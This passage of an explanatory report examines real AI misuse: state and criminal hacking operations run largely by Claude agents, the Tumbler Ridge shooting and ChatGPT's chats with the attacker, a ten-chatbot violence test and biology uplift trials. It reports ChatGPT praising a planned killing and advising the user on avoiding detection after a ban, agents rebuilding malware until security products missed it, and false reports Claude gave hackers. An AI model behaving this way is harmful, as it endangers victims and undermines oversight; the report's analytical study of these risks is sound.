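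Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's percentage is the share of the work that Claude did, not how often the work succeeded. Anthropic said the hackers got into only a few of their 30 or so targets, and Murray suggested that Claude's false reports might explain the low success rate.

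The attribution to China also drew questions. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one, and wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. Klein pointed to overlaps with the computers and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and to targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers kept office hours and took a break on a Chinese holiday, but that he could not reveal all the evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the whole report as scaremongering to promote regulation.

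These doubts weaken the claims about how autonomous the campaign was and who ran it, but they have much less effect on the claim that hackers used Claude Code to break into real organisations. Even Murray thought that many of the tasks in an intrusion were close enough to programming for the tool to handle.

### A zero-day exploit with signs of AI authorship

In May 2026 Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Google believed the criminals had developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had identified.

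The flaw, in a popular tool for administering computer systems, let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminals were working together and planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google named no victims and thinks it may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered with the exploit's use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

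Anthropic can read the requests that hackers send to Claude, but Google had no such record in this case and does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, an unusual number of explanatory notes and a made-up severity score for the flaw. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw rests partly on its type, a contradiction in the program's logic, which standard scanning tools tend to miss and language models are increasingly good at spotting. Google Threat Intelligence Group expressed "high confidence" that AI had supported both finding the flaw and writing the script.

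John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that for every such exploit Google could trace to AI, there were probably many more. He may well be right, because a criminal who tidied up the code would remove most signs of AI use. That also means nobody can estimate the total from the cases investigators recognise.

### Spies and data thieves in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which agents worked with much less supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more restricted Mythos-class models.

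One operation looked like Russian state espionage. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group, based on its methods, its targets and earlier public reporting. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and makers of military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

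The hackers chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows when needed. Claude helped write the malicious software, set up the fake websites, run commands on victims' computers and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products could detect the group's software. When one could, they rebuilt the software and tested it again until it went undetected. This matters to defenders because a spy agency used to need time and skilled labour to get around a new detection rule, and now it may need very little of either.

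In July, Microsoft had already published an account of one part of this campaign, an attack on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. That account supports Anthropic's description of the attack, though not necessarily of Claude's role in it.

Other hackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. They got hold of passwords and access keys, gave AI agents a general goal and left them to work out how each victim's systems were arranged. The agents did nearly all the work, and the hackers often did not understand the systems they were attacking. After breaking into one software provider, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and they gathered login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

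The hackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and posted the material on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they said they could control car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic reported this only as the hackers' claim.

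Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the ShinyHunters affiliates and worked with victims, other companies and governments to limit the damage. But the thieves had also stolen keys that let a customer's software use Claude, and they used one of these keys to run further attacks for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Banning a thief's own account does not stop attacks made with a stolen key, and it could take some time to notice that someone other than the customer is using it.

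### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable it had found, not as typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts for which they had enough information to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample is not random.

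Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The score is the sum of three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Suppose a criminal gets working malware from Claude but has not attacked anyone yet, and the parts score 25, 30 and 0 (invented numbers). The total is 55, whereas multiplying the parts would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to notice such a person before there is a victim. The score helps show which accounts deserve attention, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed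 or measure how much damage one has done.

The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Hackers may have been doing more dangerous things with Claude, but better detection alone could produce the same rise. Suppose that 300 serious hackers and 400 minor ones misuse the model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 100 of the serious hackers and 200 of the minor ones, so serious hackers make up 33% of those caught. The company then improves its filters for serious attacks, and in the second half it catches 250 serious hackers and 200 minor ones. Serious hackers now make up 56% of those caught, even though there are no more of them than before.

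Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. As evidence of a real change, they point out that users asked for more help with finding accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically, and less with building tools and writing fraudulent messages. We would expect this if hackers were moving from preparation to live attacks. However, the same filters selected the accounts that show these trends, so better detection may have contributed to them too.

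Another problem is that Anthropic designed the score, calculated it partly from its own filters and internal intelligence, and set the boundaries between low, medium and high risk. Many accounts moved from low to medium, so if they were close to the boundary, a modest change in typical scores could explain much of the rise. An outside group could test this by scoring a sample of the accounts without knowing when Anthropic had banned them. Even then, nobody could tell from a percentage of banned accounts how many hackers use AI or whether attacks overall are increasing.

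The number of methods a hacker used was a poor guide to risk, and this result does not depend much on the trend. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used about 30 methods, as did dozens of medium-risk users. The group differed in how it had linked its methods, which let an agent go from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

### How far attacks now run without people

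In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. They thought autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. People therefore broke the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong.

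That explanation no longer fits the September cases. Anthropic describes agents that broke into systems and stole data from several victims in parallel for hours or days, with little human input. Agents that can do this no longer need someone to correct every small mistake. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning stolen data into money, but now mainly because they cared about those decisions.

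By November the February finding was out of date, even on a strict reading. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google had identified a successful attack by an AI system called exploit_agent. Google said that such tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of traces for investigators. This is a real weakness for spies who hope to stay in a network for months, but it matters much less to thieves who can copy a customer database in an afternoon.

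More automation does not always mean more harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. An autonomous agent might try and fail to break into a thousand small companies, while a careful person using the same model breaks into a government ministry. Automation lets attackers make more attempts at lower cost, but the damage also depends on which systems they reach and what they do there.

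### Uplift without a control group

Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as the harm that hackers caused with AI beyond what they would have caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This definition is reasonable, but the cases don't show how much harm the same hackers would have done to the same organisations without Claude. The ShinyHunters collective had stolen data on a large scale before, and Russian intelligence would have been interested in Ukrainian drones without AI.

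The best evidence of uplift is the labour saved. In the GTG-1002 example, the operator spent two to ten minutes on an attack that took Claude one to four hours. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise about 24 to 30 such attacks at once, if approvals never clashed and nothing else needed attention. The false reports alone would have lowered that number. Still, the ratio is consistent with Klein's estimate that the operation would have needed about ten people without AI.

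Cheaper labour also changes who is worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a small company takes $20,000 of skilled work and brings an average ransom of $15,000. The attack would lose $5,000. If agents reduce the cost to $5,000, the same attack makes a profit of $10,000, even though the company's wealth and defences haven't changed. Shao (2026) drew attention to this argument in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*. It extends to whole intrusions a prediction that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018 about fraudulent messages.

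There are signs that agents let hackers do things beyond their own skill, though this is harder to establish. Several thieves relied on agents to make sense of systems they did not understand. In another case from Anthropic's September report, one French-speaking activist used agents to help gain internal access to at least 14 organisations connected with European politics. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This expert judgment is plausible, but Anthropic was assessing its own product and had seen only the people it caught.

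Marginal risk also depends on how well organisations defend themselves. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new type of attack. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fraudulent messages, all of which security teams know how to defend against. An organisation that applies these defences promptly would probably have kept out many of the attackers, whether or not they used Claude. Many organisations do not, and AI agents can search for them much faster than a person could.

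If Anthropic closed every criminal's account, some of the hackers would switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own machines. The benefit of closing the accounts therefore depends on how much more Claude helps hackers than the next best model available, which may be only a little even if AI in general helps them a lot. None of the published cases measures that difference. A controlled trial could measure it by giving similar teams the same practice network but different models, then comparing how far each team got and how many hours it needed.

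National crime figures cannot yet show how much AI has increased cybercrime. Attacks that steal data have increased, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI had probably been a secondary cause, and that better detection might explain some of the increase. They added that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. If so, average figures could hide a large effect on the least skilled criminals.

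### Human aims carried out by agents

All these operations count as misuse because people chose the goals, but the agents used many of the abilities that an AI system would need to do the same things without being asked.

The overlap is especially clear in the Russian-linked case, where agents were instructed to keep rebuilding malicious software until security products missed it. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would need a similar ability to avoid detection. It would also need to find computing power, and thieves used stolen Claude keys to get computing power that somebody else paid for.

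Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The hacking cases provide a good deal of evidence about capability. They also show that people will readily provide an environment, including tools, passwords and permission to continue overnight. But they provide almost no evidence about the tendency, and none that Claude wanted any of this or would have begun it unprompted, since the agents were pursuing goals that their users had given them.

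Comparing misuse with autonomous-system risk by counting incidents is difficult because the same incident can fall into either category. GTG-1002 is entirely misuse if incidents are classified by who chose the goal, but by Anthropic's figures, an AI system did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Classifying by who chose the goal will make misuse look like the larger danger for as long as people keep giving agents criminal goals, even while the agents' ability to do harm without people is growing. Classifying by who did the work would treat an AI system that followed criminals' instructions as if it had defied them.

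Claude's errors complicate the comparison further. Claude failed its user when it gave GTG-1002 passwords that did not work, but this protected some of the intended victims. Developers are trying to remove such errors to serve honest customers, and without better safeguards, removing them would also help spies.

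## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and other planned violence

The hackers in Anthropic's reports used agents to do much of their hacking. Someone planning a shooting has to carry it out in person, so an AI assistant can contribute mostly information and encouragement. The best-documented case is the attack of February 10, 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself. She had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI had closed her first account eight months before the attack but had not told the police.

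### From the first ban to the courtroom

- June 2025: OpenAI's automated system flagged the account after conversations about gun violence. Employees reviewed it and closed it. They also considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).
- After the ban: Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people it had already banned, but the system missed her.
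- February 10, 2026: She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at a nearby secondary school. She also wounded 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).
- Later in February: OpenAI found the second account after her name became public, and gave it to the police.
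- April 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to a local newspaper for not alerting the police to the first account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.
- September 2026: Teachers and students from the school brought 30 lawsuits, adding to seven from victims' families, as Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The province sued too. OpenAI argued that the cases, filed in California, belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.
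- December 2026: On December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep all the chats in the court filings secret. Five days later the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quoted them.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. A hearing on the company's motion to dismiss is scheduled for February 11, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

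### What the complaint quotes and what it infers

The complaint quotes or describes chats in which ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice about firearms, helped her with a weapon part, and wrote a mock news story and a mock Wikipedia entry based on her wish to kill. In one chat, ChatGPT told her that killing a certain number of people would make her infamous and worshipped. She mentioned in a chat on the second account that OpenAI had closed the first for violent content, and ChatGPT advised her on avoiding detection. Its last message to her, on the day of the attack, was about school shootings.

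These passages are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, although the plaintiffs chose them. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but that isn't a denial that ChatGPT wrote the passages. The public can't yet check how typical the passages are. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the two sides still have to negotiate over releasing the complete logs.

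The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused because the police would have needed chat logs that could expose it to lawsuits and lower its valuation. In its suit, the province says Altman was among the leaders who overruled the staff. It bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Emails or testimony could show fairly easily whether investigators made the recommendation, but the leaders' reasons for rejecting it will be harder to prove.

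OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that the company was protecting its valuation, its image or a stock-market listing. It says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It adds that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs.

These figures are all consistent with the quoted chats. A model can refuse 1,800 requests and still comply with a few dangerous ones, and a persistent user may need only a few. If many of the refusals concerned violence, they could even help the plaintiffs, because a long series of refused requests from one person is a warning sign.

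The two sides also disagree about updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025, which the plaintiffs say made violent material easier to get. OpenAI replies that after a series of cautious answers, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version and said she would use another company's model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. The plaintiffs' complaint quotes a chat from the day of the attack, so she did not stop completely.

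### "Credible and imminent planning"

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister that the account did not meet the threshold for a referral because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

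"Credible" and "imminent" are separate conditions. If a user describes a shooting in convincing detail and says it will take place next spring, the threat is credible, but few people would call it imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so a strict reading of "imminent" could have ruled out a referral even if every reviewer had believed she was serious. Such a test works better for someone who is about to act than for someone who plans slowly, even though slow planning gives the police more time to intervene.

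OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

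According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, automated tools flag an account, and trained employees then read the conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They send the most worrying cases for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The risk must still be both imminent and credible, but reviewers can now reach that conclusion with less explicit evidence.

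According to O'Leary's letter, work on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, which means it started before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention a second review of accounts closed under the old criteria, though one might have identified Van Rootselaar's in time.

### Missed threats and false reports

A company that reports more users to the police will miss fewer attackers, but it will also send officers to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs.

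Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test produces mostly false reports. Suppose that 500 million people use an assistant and that 100 of them are planning an attack. A loose test catches 90 of the planners and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users. A strict test catches only 50 planners but wrongly reports just one in 2 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Loose test | Strict test |
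|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 90 | 50 |
| Planners missed | 10 | 50 |
| Other people reported | 5,000 | 250 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 1.8% | 17% |

The loose test catches 40 more planners than the strict one but produces 4,750 more false reports, or about 119 for each extra planner. That may be reasonable if a report leads to a phone call and a conversation with a parent, but false reports do much more harm if the police send armed officers to the door.

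This arithmetic is a strong argument against letting software report people automatically, but a weaker one in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the software had already flagged the account and, according to Edelson, about a dozen employees had looked at it. Some of them wanted to contact the police. The share of dangerous users is presumably far higher than one in 5 million among the few accounts that alarm trained reviewers that much.

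The company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that matter, which reduces privacy even for people it never reports. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* says the case raises questions about surveillance by companies as well as governments. More reporting could also discourage people from telling an assistant about violent thoughts they do not want to act on, when the assistant might have persuaded them to get help. Someone determined to avoid the police could switch to an open-weight model.

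A warning can go to someone other than the police. OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent to possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. But these measures work only for people who have set them up, and a person planning an attack in secret is unlikely to do so.

### Is there a legal duty to warn?

In court, OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to tell the police anything. A psychotherapist can have a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, but OpenAI says it has no such duty. Even if the law did treat a chatbot company like a therapist, OpenAI could use its point about the 10,000 messages to argue that most of what Van Rootselaar wrote identified no particular victim.

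The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because therapists know their patients and have clinical training, while OpenAI's reviewers were reading messages from a stranger, some of which might have been fiction. But the reviewers had a record of the conversations, and ABC News reports that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. In a town that small, this might have been enough for the police to find her.

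Altman's apology does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to report to the RCMP, since a company can regret a decision that the law allowed. Even if it had that duty, the plaintiffs would also have to link the lack of a report to the deaths, which depends on what the RCMP would have done with one.

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the same question, though apparently with less forewarning. A gunman killed two people and wounded six. A year later, with the suspect, a student at the university, still awaiting trial, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The attorney general said chat logs from an account linked to the suspect showed that ChatGPT had given significant advice. OpenAI says its chatbot was not responsible, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

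The widow of one victim of the FSU shooting is suing OpenAI. In its September 2026 motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

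OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because its employees had reviewed the account and closed it. Courts could decide that a company must warn the police only if its staff know of a serious threat. Under that rule, the Tumbler Ridge suits might survive while the Florida suit failed. But a company could then lower its legal risk by monitoring its users less closely. Courts or legislators could prevent this by also requiring a reasonable level of monitoring, though that would further reduce users' privacy.

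Other cases involve knives or poison. In May 2025 a 16-year-old reportedly used ChatGPT to research and plan a stabbing at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, according to peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*. If accurate, the report shows that the attacker used an assistant while preparing, but not that the assistant made the attack possible or more severe. The Gates lawsuit, filed in November 2026, concerns a poisoning.

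### A test of ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to measure how often chatbots help people who seem to be planning violence. In November and December 2025, testers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, and collected 720 responses. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the prompts contained clues to the user's outlook, such as racist language.

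The chatbots differed widely, but overall they gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each helped in more than half |
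| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in more than half and discouraged violence in 76% |

Claude accounts for most of the discouragement. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, the other nine discouraged violence in only about 5% of theirs.

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading", according to peq42, and said it had since updated its models. Gizmodo also thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses, Claude's 76% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more if answers within a scenario tended to be similar. But an error of that size cannot explain the difference between a chatbot that helped every time and one that refused more than half the time.

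A more serious problem is that the test did not compare the chatbots' answers with the results of a web search. For example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a tester who asked about school violence, but universities publish such maps themselves. The test therefore measured whether the chatbots would help, but it cannot show how much their help would have added to a web search. The testers could have put the same questions to a search engine and had an independent expert compare the results without knowing their source.

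The test may also have missed some of the danger. Its figures imply an average of four responses per scenario from each chatbot, while Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT for more than a year. A chatbot that refuses at first may comply later, but a short test would count it as safe.

The results show that chatbots could refuse more reliably with the technology of late 2025, since Claude and My AI refused more than half the time and the other eight did not. To judge whether those refusals had a downside, one would also need to know how often each chatbot turned away innocent users, such as a student writing an essay about a school shooting.

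### What Van Rootselaar might have done without ChatGPT

Van Rootselaar could have got much of what ChatGPT gave her from other sources, since general information about firearms and past shootings is on the web. According to OpenAI, she also said she would switch to another AI model. She may also have had a human accomplice. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the attack, alleging that the woman chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police.

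Help with a particular weapon part is harder to replace than general information, because the answer has to fit the user's specific problem. Without ChatGPT, she might have had to ask someone knowledgeable or go through more trial and error. She might also have given up on the part and attacked anyway, or found an answer within an hour. The excerpts in the complaint aren't enough to tell which would have happened.

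She also might not have used a substitute even if one was available. Strangers she asked for help might have called the police, and searching through many pages takes patience. An assistant that answers privately and immediately removes both obstacles, so it may lead someone to prepare more thoroughly even if every fact it supplies is public.

The answer also depends on which change one imagines. If ChatGPT had not existed, Van Rootselaar would not have had its help, but OpenAI would have had no account to flag in June 2025. If ChatGPT had refused every dangerous request, she might have moved to a less cautious model, perhaps one that nobody monitored. If OpenAI had called the police in June, she would still have received the same answers up to then, but officers would have had eight months to find her before the shooting.

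A monitored assistant can reduce the risk of an attack as well as add to it, because it can produce a warning that a library book or an open-weight model on a home computer would not. This matters for the comparison with autonomous AI because some of the harm in cases like Tumbler Ridge may be preventable without making models behave better, if companies act on the warnings they already receive.

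### Whether encouragement counts separately

An assessment of marginal risk based only on whether the information was already on the web leaves out encouragement. The effect of encouragement depends much more than that of information on who gives it and how often. Few people would discuss mass murder with a teenager for months, at any hour, and tell her that it would make her famous, but an assistant can do this without growing tired or alarmed.

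GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, distinguishes chatbots built to recruit terrorists from ordinary one-to-one conversations that radicalise a lonely and susceptible user. It considers the second kind rare but perhaps the more likely problem in the near term. It also reports that thousands of people have used chatbots modelled on real murderers, including school shooters.

The ten chatbots tested encouraged violence much less often than they gave practical help with it. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times, which is about a tenth of its responses if it gave 72. In most of the other failures, a chatbot answered a dangerous question as if it were an ordinary one. Chatbots might avoid many of these failures if they were better at recognizing dangerous requests, but a chatbot that flatters its users can encourage them even when they haven't asked for anything dangerous.

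The encouragement may not be to blame. Someone who has already decided to kill may look for a listener who agrees, in which case the agreement reflects the intention rather than causing it. ChatGPT also told Van Rootselaar more than 500 times to seek professional help, and anyone who thinks its praise influenced her has to explain why those messages did not. However, praise that fits what a person already wants may well influence them more than advice that conflicts with it.

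Investigators also mostly read the chats of people who went on to attack someone. They rarely see the chats of people who had violent fantasies but never acted on them, including anyone a chatbot talked out of violence. Without these cases, assistants could look more or less dangerous than they are.

Researchers could not ethically run an experiment in which a model encourages people to commit murder. But AI companies update their models often, and an update can change how a model responds to violent talk. A company could follow users it had flagged shortly before such an update and compare them with similar users it had flagged earlier, to see whether the first group's later messages became more or less violent. It would have to account for users who switched to another model, as Van Rootselaar said she would.

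## Trials of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology

An infectious disease can keep spreading long after an attack, while a shooter can harm only the people within reach. Biology is therefore the usual example of how a person with an AI assistant might cause mass death without any autonomous AI. Whether this kind of help could lead to catastrophe sooner than autonomous AI depends heavily on how much an assistant can help someone in a laboratory.

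Anthropic filters biology requests to its model Claude Fable 5 and passes the blocked ones to a less capable model. It accepted this drawback for users because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

But laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. A beginner with excellent instructions may still ruin every sample. Researchers have therefore measured how much AI helps by running trials in which some beginners work with AI models and others have only the internet.

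### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest of these trials in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The trial enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before learning which group they were in.

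Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks modelled part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but did not involve handling a dangerous one. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve, but participants had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

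The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

In the other results, the group that had the models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on one routine task, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The latter difference would normally count as statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks in two overlapping sets of people, so one such result could be due to chance.

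The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who gets far into a task has also completed its earlier steps. A few capable or persistent people can therefore put their group ahead on many steps at once.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models could therefore have hindered people moderately or helped them considerably, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

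### How much a null result rules out

The main comparison depends on only nine people who finished. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly have been from about 1.6% to 17%.

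Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% completion to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence that models do not help at all.

The trial can rule out the large benefit that many experts expected from mid-2025 models under these conditions, but it can't rule out a modest one. Forecasters predicted that models would enable 27% of beginners to finish, which would have been about 21 of the 77. Only four finished, which would have been extremely unlikely if the forecast were right.

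An earlier, even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a laboratory task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Some had only the internet, and the others also had OpenAI's o1 model. The results slightly favoured the model, but the difference was not significant, and with ten people only a very large difference would have been. If each group had five people, even four successes against one would not have been significant, because a gap that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about one time in ten.

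### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the Active Site results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. As Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the panel had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table shows their median predictions for the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks.

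| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology experts' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two median forecasts imply that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The whole panel's medians imply a ratio of more than two. So the specialists may have misjudged the beginners' ability more than the models' effect, though 17 people are too few to be sure.

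The panel also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with models and only 5% without. The forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill affected the risk, but that a fivefold increase in beginners' success rate would raise the risk less than fivefold.

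### Beginners at a computer

Trials of computer-based work have produced much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested 57 beginners in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They worked on eight sets of problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

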